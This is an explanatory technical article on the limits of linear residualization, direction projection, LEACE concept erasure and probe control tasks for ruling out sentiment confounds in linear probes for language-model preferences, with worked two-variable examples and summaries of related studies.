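# Limits of linear residualization and probe control tasks for ruling out sentiment confounds

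## What a sentiment confound is and how researchers try to rule it out

A sentiment confound is a possible error in research on the preferences of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers record a model's internal state while it processes the description of an option, and they look for a pattern in that state that predicts whether the model will choose the option. If they find one, they may conclude that it represents how much the model values things. But descriptions of attractive options also tend to sound pleasant, so the pattern might represent only the pleasantness of the words. Researchers use two standard methods to try to rule this out, linear residualization and control tasks. In residualization, they subtract sentiment from the data and test the prediction again. In a control task, they train the same prediction method on meaningless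 labels to measure how well it can do when there is nothing real to find.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, has 62 layers, and each activation has 5,376 numbers. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a channel that all the model's components share. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the activation at a given layer is a running total of what earlier layers contributed.

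To find out whether activations contain some piece of information, researchers train a linear probe, which is a linear regression or linear classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts the property in question. For a numerical property the prediction is

ŷ = w · x + b,

where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the predictions come close to the known values on a set of examples. The weight vector also defines a direction in the space of possible activations: two texts receive different predictions only if their activations differ along w.

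Many concepts seem to have their own direction, and sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds, is one of the clearest cases. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of models a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. A linear probe can therefore pick up sentiment very easily, even if researchers built it for another purpose. Barez and colleagues warn about this problem in general, noting that a probe for parts of speech can score well by detecting how common a word is, because word frequency correlates with part of speech.

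### From choices to utilities

A probe for preferences needs a number to predict for each option. The usual source of such numbers is a procedure from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who showed models two outcomes at a time ("You receive a pet parrot" is one of their examples) and asked which the model preferred. They put each question 20 times, ten times in each order, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first. To the resulting frequencies they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

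P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means get 50 percent each. If the gap between the means equals the denominator, the better outcome wins 84 percent of the time, and if the gap is twice as large it wins about 98 percent. Fitting works backwards from the observed choices to the values of μ and σ that best reproduce them.

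A utility in this sense summarizes choices and implies nothing about feelings. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary. If the choices are too erratic for any ranking to describe, the utilities summarize them badly. To check for this, researchers hold back some comparisons and count how often the model picked the option with the higher utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues got 92.0 percent, against 50.3 percent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same check with a threshold of 85 percent, and all 28 of its fitted rankings passed.

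Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict utilities from activations. The probe did little better than chance in the smallest model they tried, which had about a billion parameters, but in a model with 70 billion parameters its accuracy came close to that of the fitted utilities.

### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, took this approach further with Gemma-3-27B and a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Their options were 6,000 tasks, each a single user request, from five public collections:

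| Collection | Kind of task |
|---|---|
| WildChat | real requests to ChatGPT |
| Alpaca | short instructions and questions |
| MATH | competition mathematics |
| BailBench | harmful requests of the sort that models refuse |
| STRESS-TEST | requests that put a model's values in conflict |

The model saw two tasks and chose one to complete. According to an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the model had to begin its answer with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then carry out that task. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility for each task. They then ran every task through the model by itself and recorded the activation at the end of the request, which for Gemma was at the special token that closes the user's turn and for Qwen at the last token before the reply. The probe therefore had to predict how a task would fare against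 others using an activation recorded when the model saw only that task and had no choice to make.

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on 4,000 tasks. Gemma's probe has more than 4,000 weights, so an ordinary regression could fit almost any 4,000 scores exactly without finding anything general. They therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and set the size of the penalty on another 1,000 tasks. They tested the probe on the remaining 1,000, using utilities from an independent round of choices. Its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen, or roughly 75 and 89 percent of the variance. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

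Gilg and colleagues call the probe's weight vector the preference vector. They argue that it is an evaluative representation, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation represents some other property. In their example, a model may represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. Predictive accuracy cannot show which kind a probe has found, so they also changed the model's persona and instructions, and added the vector to Gemma's activations to see whether its choices changed. They do not claim that the vector is the only direction that carries preferences, since they projected it out and found others that still predict utilities.

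### How tone could pass for value

The tasks at the two ends of Gemma's ranking illustrate the problem. Near the top, Gilg and colleagues list a request for an "engaging" and "constructive" piece of storytelling and another for a comedic story set in the world of a television series. Near the bottom are a question about bribing disgruntled employees to leak information and one about which herbal supplements a seller can falsely advertise as reversing aging. Someone who knew nothing about the model and rated only how pleasant each request's words were would put these four in roughly the right order.

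Let s be the sentiment of a task's text and u the task's utility. Sentiment can confound a probe for u when s and u correlate across the tasks and the activations encode s. If the probe's weight vector were the sentiment direction, its predictions would correlate with u about as strongly as s does. Testing the probe on new tasks from the same five collections would not reveal this, because s and u would correlate in those tasks too.

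The preference vector is unlikely to track tone alone. Tone alone could produce a correlation of 0.867 with utility only if tone and utility were themselves correlated at least that strongly. Mathematics is evidence against this, because a competition problem has almost no tone, yet *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* names mathematics, along with fiction, as a topic that Gemma strongly prefers. The probe may instead combine topic, harmfulness, tone and perhaps some real valuation, which is much harder to rule out because a single correlation does not show how much each contributes.

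Comparisons with text encoders, which are models that turn text into vectors, show roughly how well a probe can predict preferences from content alone. In the earlier write-up, which used a different pool of 10,000 tasks, a probe on a small encoder's vectors reached a correlation of 0.35 on topics absent from its training, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma's activations. Gilg and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much stronger encoder, and the probes on both language models still did better. This is decent evidence that the preference vector contains more than a description of the task, but it does not isolate sentiment, because an encoder's vectors mix tone with the text's other features.

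There is also reason to expect sentiment and value to overlap. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) derived a "valence axis" from activations recorded while a model classified 80 single words, such as "Correct" and "Incorrect", as positive or negative. According to Gilg and colleagues' summary, this axis causally controls the model's choices in value judgement, in sentiment analysis and in telling true statements from false ones. If a model uses one axis for all of these, a probe for value will tend to find that axis.

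Some of the confusion comes from the word "positive", which can describe a text, a state of the model or an option. A text's sentiment is a property of its words, and a human rater can score it without access to the model. The valence a model represents is where its activations lie between a positive and a negative pole. Utilities measure the value the model places on an option, as shown by its choices. A request for help with a eulogy could be sad in its wording, and the model could represent it as sad but might still choose it over most other tasks. Researchers can estimate the text's sentiment and the model's valence separately. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) builds one direction from contrasts between emotions, without sentiment labels, and another from texts labelled by sentiment, then measures the angle between the two.

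*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separates the effect of wording from that of internal valence. A model wrote passages about two imaginary "zones" with meaningless names. The researchers then fed the passages back to it. While it processed the passages about one zone, they added to its activations a vector that distinguishes descriptions of positive mental states from descriptions of negative ones. After that, they stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Although the visible words were identical in every condition, the added valence shifted the choice in proportion to its strength. The effect was robust in five of seven models. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, so the result does not carry over directly to the preference vector.

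In a different version of the experiment, the model wrote its passages under the influence of the added vector, which changed their tone. When Berg and Kaiser had the model process those passages afresh with the vector switched off, the text alone shifted its choice. So tone can sometimes affect choices, and its causal role behind a preference probe is an open question. Tone may be a confounder, which changes the probe's score and correlates with the choices only because both tone and choices depend on the task. It may be a step towards valuation, as when the model uses grim wording as evidence that a request is harmful. Or it may be part of valuation, if pleasantness is one of the things the model prefers and it would choose the more cheerful of two otherwise equal tasks.

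### Removing sentiment, and training on meaningless labels

One defence is to take sentiment out and see whether the probe still works. In the simplest version, researchers find a sentiment direction v and replace each activation h with

h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v,

which has no component left along v. They can also give every text a sentiment score, regress the activations or the utilities on that score, and keep only what the regression fails to predict, which is residualization. Gilg and colleagues name residualization as a use for their record of which collection each task came from, and a sentiment score can take the same place. The two versions are close relatives of linear concept erasure, an edit of the activations after which no linear probe can predict a concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the label of every text is known, the smallest edit that leaves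 zero covariance between activations and labels is exactly the residual from such a regression, plus a constant. A small independent project, *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human*, shows the defence in everyday use. Its author trained a probe for "pro-human values" on 135 pairs of responses, acknowledged that the resulting direction "could actually be sentiment", and projected sentiment and text length out of it. The cosine between the final direction and a valence direction built from separate texts was about zero, meaning that the two were at right angles. The inference runs as follows: if a probe predicts preferences about as well without sentiment as with it, then sentiment was not the source of its success, and the direction tracks something else, for which value is the leading candidate.

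The other defence tests the probe's capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling, so a high score may reveal little about the model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained the same kind of probe on these tags, which it could learn only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control task. For numerical targets, researchers can shuffle the values instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly permuted the target values among the examples, retrained the probe, and averaged the results of ten such runs. To apply this procedure to the preference vector, researchers would shuffle the 4,000 training utilities among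 the tasks, fit the same ridge probe to the same activations, and test it on held-out tasks, where its correlation with the utilities should fall to about zero. If the probe performs much better with the real utilities than with the shuffled ones, researchers infer that its accuracy comes from information in the activations rather than from an ability to fit any labels.

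## What removing a sentiment direction guarantees

Researchers who say they controlled for sentiment may mean any of four procedures. One changes the utilities, one changes the probe's weight vector, and two change the activations. Readers can easily assume that a simple procedure guarantees as much as a stronger one.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | What is then true |
|---|---|---|---|
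| Regressing utilities on sentiment | a utility and a sentiment score for each task | the part of each utility that the score fails to predict | the remaining utilities have zero correlation with the score |
| Making the weight vector orthogonal | a preference vector and a sentiment direction | a weight vector at right angles to the sentiment direction | shifting an activation along the sentiment direction leaves the probe's score unchanged |
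| Projecting the direction out of the activations | activations and a sentiment direction | activations with no component along that direction | no probe can use that component |
| Linear concept erasure | activations and a sentiment label for each text | activations with zero covariance with the labels | no linear probe can predict the labels with a lower expected loss than a constant guess |

### Adjusting the utilities

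As before, let u be a task's utility and s its sentiment score. Residualization replaces u with u − a − bs, where a + bs is the line that best predicts u from s. Across the tasks used to fit the line, these residuals have exactly zero correlation with s. Residualization doesn't change the activations, so they still contain as much information about sentiment. Researchers then train a probe to predict the residuals from the activations, reasoning that information about sentiment won't help predict a target unrelated to sentiment.

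After tone is regressed out of the utilities, a probe's predictions can still correlate with tone, depending on how the probe is trained. Suppose the activations contain only two numbers, x₁ for a request's tone and x₂ for how harmless it is. Each has variance 1, and they correlate at 0.8 because harmless requests usually sound pleasant. If the utility equals x₂, regressing it on tone leaves x₂ − 0.8x₁. An ordinary regression probe trained on this target recovers the weights (−0.8, 1), and its predictions have no correlation with tone.

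Ridge regression, which Gilg and colleagues used for the preference vector, gives a different answer. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that it puts on each principal component of the activations. Principal components are mutually uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

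where λ is the size of the penalty and n is the number of examples. The penalty shrinks weights most where the variance is small. In the example, the activations have a variance of 1.8 along the direction in which tone and harmlessness rise together, and only 0.2 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The probe needs this second direction to cancel tone out. If λ/n equals 1, the weights are proportional to (−0.4, 1) and the predictions correlate with tone at about 0.55. As the penalty grows, the correlation climbs back towards 0.8. Researchers who residualize utilities should therefore measure how strongly the probe's predictions correlate with sentiment, since the way they built the target does not settle it.

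### Why orthogonal weight vectors are not enough

A second option is to leave the utilities alone and edit the finished probe. Given a weight vector w and a sentiment direction v, researchers replace w with

w′ = w − (w · v / ‖v‖²) v,

which is at right angles to v. The public project on "pro-human values" edited its direction in this way, and its evidence that the result was not sentiment was a cosine near zero.

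Because w′ · v = 0, adding any multiple of v to an activation leaves the score of the edited probe as it was. But real texts do not differ along v alone. A more pleasant request usually also differs in its topic, its politeness and its harmlessness, and the probe may respond to any of these. How closely two probes agree on real texts depends on the covariance of their scores, which is

Cov(w · x, v · x) = wᵀΣv.

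Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine is computed from wᵀv, which does not include Σ, so a zero cosine guarantees zero correlation only if the activations have the same variance in every direction.

In the two-number example, a sentiment probe that reads only tone has v = (1, 0), and a preference probe that reads only harmlessness has w = (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, but the covariance of their scores, wᵀΣv, is the off-diagonal entry of Σ, which is 0.8. Since both scores have variance 1, their correlation is also 0.8, and the two sets of scores share 64 percent of their variance. The vector (−0.8, 1) gives scores that are uncorrelated with tone, yet its cosine with v is about −0.62. The cosine between two probes therefore doesn't show whether their scores are correlated.

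The arithmetic, including the cosine of 0, is the same whatever x₂ stands for. The orthogonal probe detects something that only accompanies tone if x₂ is harmlessness, but it detects tone itself if x₂ is a second trace of tone, perhaps left by the last sentence of the request.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured how much this matters in a real model. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones in several domains, such as definitions, logic and fiction, and tested each probe on the others. They then tried to predict these results from the angles between the weight vectors. The ordinary cosine explained 56 percent of the variation. A version weighted by the covariance matrix,

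wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) √(vᵀΣv)),

which is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores, explained 98 percent. In one of their simulations the ordinary cosine explained only 1 percent. The activations had 8,192 numbers but, by their estimate, fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Much of a weight vector can therefore lie in directions where the activations barely vary. Those parts affect the cosine and have almost no effect on the scores.

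Two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about ±0.014, so finding that a preference vector is nearly orthogonal to sentiment does little to rule out a sentiment confound.

### Projecting a direction out of the activations

The third procedure subtracts the component along v from every activation. An unchanged probe gives the edited activations exactly the scores that w′ gives the original ones, so for that probe the subtraction is equivalent to editing its weights. But researchers can also train a new probe on the edited activations to see whether it still detects sentiment, which is a refit test, or let the model continue from them and observe its behaviour. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the activations for positive and negative versions of a text, subtracts the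 part along a shared sentiment direction, and tests whether the remainder varies with usage, such as formal or casual wording.

How much sentiment the projection removes depends on how v was chosen. It can be the weight vector of a sentiment probe, or the mean activation of positive texts minus the mean activation of negative texts, which *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses as its reference direction. These two vectors usually differ. In the formula of Emneby and colleagues, the probe's weight on each component is the component's covariance with the target, divided by the sum of the component's variance and the penalty. The difference of means is proportional to the covariances alone.

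In the example, a regression probe for tone has the weights (1, 0), because x₁ is tone. The vector of covariances with tone is (1, 0.8), because harmlessness also covaries with tone. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves x₂ untouched, so a new probe can still recover 64 percent of the variance in tone from it. Projecting out (1, 0.8) leaves only x₂ − 0.8x₁, from which a linear probe can recover nothing about tone. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses the name Mean Projection for the version of this second edit that projects out the difference of means. It contrasts this with iterative nullspace projection, which deletes the weight vector of one probe, trains another and repeats.

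### Linear guardedness

Mean Projection works because of a theorem in *LEACE*. Let Z be the label of a text, say positive or negative. Activations linearly guard Z if no linear probe can predict Z with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one chooses. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of the two losses. Squared error and the logistic loss, on which most probes train, both qualify. The theorem makes three conditions equivalent:

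1. The activations linearly guard the label.
2. The mean activation is the same for every class, so that positive and negative texts have the same average.
3. Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.

To get from equal means to guardedness, take any linear probe and look at the positive texts alone. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The probe's average loss on these texts is therefore at least the loss at its average prediction. Since the probe is linear, its average prediction is its prediction for the average activation. The same holds for the negative texts, and together this gives

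E[L(w · x + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(w · E[x | Z] + b, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss the probe would have if every text were at the mean of its class. If the two means are equal, every text would get the same prediction, and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess. The probe therefore cannot beat the best constant guess.

The converse needs only one suitable loss, and the paper uses the logistic loss in its general, many-class form. Suppose that under this loss no probe improves on the best constant guess. Then a small change of the weights away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the slope of the loss at that point is zero. The slope turns out to be a multiple of the difference between the class means, which must therefore be zero as well. If the means did differ, tilting the weights slightly towards the difference would help. The third condition follows from the identity

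Cov(xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[xᵢ | Z = j] − E[xᵢ]),

where Zⱼ is 1 for texts in class j and 0 for the rest. Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

The theorem gives a test for any affine edit, meaning one that multiplies each activation by a matrix A and adds a constant. If c is the vector of covariances between the activations and the label, these covariances become Ac after the edit. The edit produces guardedness if and only if Ac = 0. Projecting out c passes this test, but projecting out a probe's weight vector passes only if that vector is parallel to c.

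### The smallest sufficient edit

Many edits satisfy Ac = 0, including one that replaces every activation with the same vector and so erases everything else too. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that moves the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance. It has three steps:

1. *Whitening.* Subtract the mean activation μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). Afterwards the variance is 1 in every direction and nothing correlates with anything else.
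2. *Projection.* Find the component of each whitened activation along Σ^(−1/2)c, the direction that now carries all the covariance with the label.
3. *Unwhitening.* Multiply this component by Σ^(1/2) to return it to the original coordinates, and subtract it from the original activation.

In one line, with P for the projection in the second step,

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

When some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces Σ^(−1/2). The edit removes one direction in the whitened space for a two-class label, and at most k − 1 directions for a label with k classes.

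For a single label, LEACE regresses each number in the activation on ŝ, the best linear prediction of sentiment from the activation, and keeps the residual. In the two-number example, ŝ is x₁, so the edit turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁). This moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 1.64, compared with 1.78 for projecting out the covariance vector.

LEACE does less damage than orthogonal projection because it can use the rest of the activation to restore the part of the deleted component that is unrelated to the label. *LEACE* gives an example with two numbers, x₁ and x₁ + Z, where Z is the label, x₁ is unrelated to it, and each equals 1 or −1 at random. The best orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero, which moves the data a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with x₁, which halves that distance. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the activations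 have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, deleting the difference-of-means direction is the same edit as LEACE.

Real activations are far from that case, and the choice of edit can change a study's conclusion. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and measured how well they then predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An eraser that projects out the covariance directions without whitening raised it to 3.24, although both edits stop linear classifiers from recovering the same labels. Deleting random directions had no effect. A researcher who used only the second eraser would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) also skips the whitening and acknowledges that its eraser is an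 approximation to LEACE.

An edit that is small on average can still change some activations a lot. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers a linear map that deletes one direction and leaves another unchanged. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.67 when ρ = 0.8. In early experiments for *LEACE*, repeated edits made some models' activations grow until the output was no longer a valid number. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would have increased the total variance.

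### Graded sentiment scores

Sentiment is usually a score on a scale, so there are no class means to equalize. *LEACE* extends its guarantee to this case for squared-error loss. A least-squares probe fails to beat a constant guess exactly when every component of the activation has zero covariance with the score, and the same formula gives the smallest affine edit that achieves this. The guarantee for other convex losses does not carry over to scores.

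Researchers who know the score of every text can residualize the activations on the true score instead of the predicted score ŝ that LEACE uses. This changes the activations even less than LEACE does, but it requires a score for each new text. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) notes that a fitted LEACE map needs only the activation.

If the label has several parts, such as valence and arousal scores, LEACE removes the covariance with all of them. The representation can lose one dimension for each part. *Shared Canonical Component Removal* gives a small example where the concept has as many dimensions as the representation, so the only linear map that removes all the covariance sends every input to zero. This is unlikely with 5,376 dimensions and a handful of scores.

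### The scope of the guarantee

Linear guardedness is a statement about expected loss, and it allows more than it may seem to. Suppose that half of all requests are harmless. Of the harmless requests, 80 percent sound pleasant, and of the harmful ones, 20 percent do. The activation has one number for tone and one for harmlessness, each 0 or 1. LEACE makes the first number constant and, apart from a constant, replaces the second with harmlessness − 0.6 × tone:

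| Request | Share of all requests | Remaining number |
|---|---|---|
| harmless, pleasant | 40% | 0.4 |
| harmless, unpleasant | 10% | 1.0 |
| harmful, pleasant | 10% | −0.6 |
| harmful, unpleasant | 40% | 0.0 |

Pleasant and unpleasant requests both average 0.2, so the label is guarded, and a logistic probe for tone learns only a constant. But a rule that calls every request above 0.2 pleasant is right 80 percent of the time. This is possible because the theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. The rule in effect detects harmlessness and uses it to predict tone. A nonlinear probe could recover the tone of every request, since all four values are different.

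A linear probe can also still read tone perfectly within each group. Among harmless requests, the pleasant ones have 0.4 and the unpleasant ones 1.0, so a probe trained on that group alone separates them without error. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage. They prove that when two binary labels are associated, as they are here, no representation can hide one from linear probes both overall and within each class of the other without losing all linear information about the other. They then applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models for 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and conditional leakage persisted in all four. In preference research, the equivalent would be erasing sentiment across the whole pool of 6,000 tasks and then finding that a probe can still read it among the harmful requests.

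The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. On those data, as He and colleagues point out, an optimally fitted logistic probe scores at chance by construction, so its failure is not evidence that the edit worked. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) tested the edit on new data. For three language models and seven traits, such as sycophancy and optimism, they fitted LEACE on 120 examples, trained new probes on 40 others and tested them on a further 40. Average accuracy fell from 89.3 percent to 66.3 percent, still well above the 50 percent that a perfect edit would give. Deleting a random direction left it at 89.3 percent. With so few examples and so many dimensions, the covariance estimates are rough, so the edit misses part of the concept.

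An edit fitted to one kind of text may not work on another. When Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase truth in one domain, probes for that domain fell to chance accuracy, but new probes trained on the other domains still classified those domains perfectly. An edit fitted to the sentiment of film reviews might likewise leave the sentiment of task descriptions intact.

Even on the same texts, the guarantee covers only the labels used in the fit. Suppose four texts have sentiment scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the edit leaves one number in their activations, with values 1, −2, 2 and −1. This number has zero covariance with the scores, but it averages 0.5 for the two positive texts and −0.5 for the two negative ones, so a probe for positive versus negative beats a constant guess. Researchers can remove this difference by including the positive/negative label in the fit alongside the score.

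The edit removes the sentiment direction only at the layer and tokens where researchers apply it. Later layers could use other tokens or nonlinear traces to restore what it removed. An edit to one component within a layer guarantees even less, because other components may hold the same information. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe on the outputs of one layer's twelve attention heads, which move information between tokens, explained 89.1 percent of the variance in a measure of how spread out galaxies look. Without the most informative head, a new probe on the other eleven still explained 77.1 percent.

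*LEACE* edits a whole model one layer at a time, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing and uses in the part-of-speech experiment. It edits the first layer's activations, runs the next layer on the edited activations, fits a new edit to the result, and continues through the last layer. Fitting every edit on the unedited model and then applying them all at once might not work, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

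For the preference vector, it matters at which layer sentiment is erased. Gilg and colleagues got the best predictions in Gemma at layer 32, but adding the vector to the activations changed the model's choices mainly between layers 17 and 26. Erasing sentiment at layer 32 would test what the probe can decode there, but would leave sentiment in place at the earlier layers, where the vector affects choice.

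## How sentiment survives the removal of one direction

Deleting a sentiment direction rules out a sentiment confound only if that direction holds all the sentiment information a preference probe could use. Some experiments suggest that one direction holds most of it. In others, a new probe recovers the deleted property almost perfectly, or the model behaves much as it did before the deletion.

### The case for a single direction

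The classic evidence comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), published in final form in 2024 as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. The researchers wrote one-line film reviews that differed only in an adjective and a verb, then looked for the direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones. Clustering, a logistic probe, and a search for the direction with the largest effect on the model's answers gave nearly the same vector. A direction found from 60 English adjectives also picked out cheerful and gloomy words in the French translation of a Harry Potter novel.

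The researchers then ablated the sentiment direction, which means they deleted it from the activations while the model ran. At every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B, a small open research model, they replaced the component along that direction with its average value. On one-sentence film reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point. On longer film reviews from IMDB, accuracy fell to 57 percent.

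The model stored much of this sentiment at tokens with no sentiment of their own. Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, almost half of the full effect. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one more than deleting the direction there. So nearly everything the model needed from the commas for this task lay along one direction. The researchers also swapped activations between short stories, with sentences such as "Jack loves parties", and their opposites. Punctuation had about as much influence on the model's answer as the phrases before it. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase, the full stops had 15 percent more influence than the phrases.

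This matters for the preference vector because Gilg and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations at the token that closes the user's turn. Like a comma, that token has no tone of its own. If Gemma uses it as Pythia uses commas, it holds a summary of the request's sentiment that a probe could easily pick up. Deleting sentiment only at that token would leave copies at the words and punctuation before it.

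In another published test, on Pythia-1.4B, the researchers paired texts of opposite sentiment and swapped only their components along the direction, at a single layer. The model's answer flipped for all of the artificial reviews but for only 53.5 percent of the real ones. Fitting two or three directions to the artificial reviews lowered the rate for real reviews to 49.0 and 39.4 percent, respectively, so the added directions did not capture whatever else carried sentiment in the real reviews.

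### One axis in three models

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, ran a similar test on newer models. Radwan averaged the activations from about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages differ most. After deleting this "valence axis" at every layer and token, Radwan measured how well a classifier could tell positive from negative in 872 sentences from film reviews.

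| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | 5.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | 15.8 | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | 37.2 | 99% |

Radwan also deleted three random directions from each model, which caused an average drop of at most 0.88 points. The valence axis matters more than a random direction in all three models.

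The spread from 5.5 to 37.2 points is harder to interpret because Radwan trained the logistic probe on unaltered activations and did not retrain it after removing the axis. Each drop therefore shows how much the probe relied on the axis, which can differ greatly from how much sentiment the axis held. Llama may encode most sentiment elsewhere while Qwen3-8B encodes nearly all of it on one axis. Radwan leans towards this reading and suggests that Qwen3-8B has no redundant copy of the axis in its earlier layers.

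A frozen probe can fall to chance accuracy while the activations still separate the two classes well. Suppose the activations have an average component m along the axis v, and the probe has weights w. Setting the component to zero changes the average score by −m(w · v), for positive and negative texts alike. If this shift is large enough, every text ends up on the same side of the probe's threshold, and the probe is right about half the time. Replacing the component with its average, as in the Pythia experiments, avoids this shift. Some of Qwen3-8B's fall to 50.46 percent may come from such a shift. Although Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, it showed no sign of using the axis when it wrote. Radwan found that adding the axis to its activations had no measurable effect on the sentiment of its text, although it did in Llama and Mistral models.

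Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did retrain the probe in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*. They built the same kind of axis in Qwen3-4B and measured AUC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The axis alone reached 0.832, and a logistic probe on the full activations reached 0.909. A new probe trained after the axis was deleted reached 0.907, so the probe could do almost as well without the axis. The drop was still larger than for random directions, and Radwan and colleagues conclude that the axis carries sentiment but is not the only direction that does.

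### Redundant copies and the refit test

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains such results with an activation of only two numbers. Let h = (y, y), so that the property y appears twice, and suppose that a probe for y uses only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves

h′ = (0, y).

The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y from the second number with no loss of accuracy. The model's behaviour stays the same if its later layers use the second number, but collapses if they use the first, even though y is still there.

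Redundancy of this kind can defeat a test for a sentiment confound. Suppose that the model's utilities measure only the sentiment of a request. Researchers delete the sentiment probe's direction, train a new preference probe on what remains, and find that it predicts the utilities perfectly. They wrongly conclude that the preferences are distinct from sentiment.

Exact copies are an extreme case, and how much sentiment survives depends on which direction researchers delete. Suppose y has variance 1 and the two numbers are noisy copies of it, with noise of variance 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. The best linear probe weights them 10 to 1, and its predictions correlate with y at 0.96. If researchers delete the direction (10, 1), a new probe's predictions still correlate with y at 0.67. If they instead delete (1, 1), the direction of the covariances with y, only the difference between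 the two noises remains, and a linear probe can't predict y from it. When a representation holds redundant copies of sentiment, a study that deletes a probe's weight vector is therefore more likely to leave some of it recoverable than one that uses the difference of means or LEACE.

Jiang's experiments show how redundantly trained networks can store information. The tasks require a network to track a state through a sequence, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), how a series of permutations combines, or how deeply brackets are nested. Because none of the tasks involves sentiment, the experiments show what deleting one direction can miss, but not how redundantly language models store tone.

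Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs on each task, fitted a probe for the current state, deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe at the same layer. The new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs, which covered 15 combinations of task and design with four runs each. In one bracket network, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and in one parity network it went from 0.987 to 0.988.

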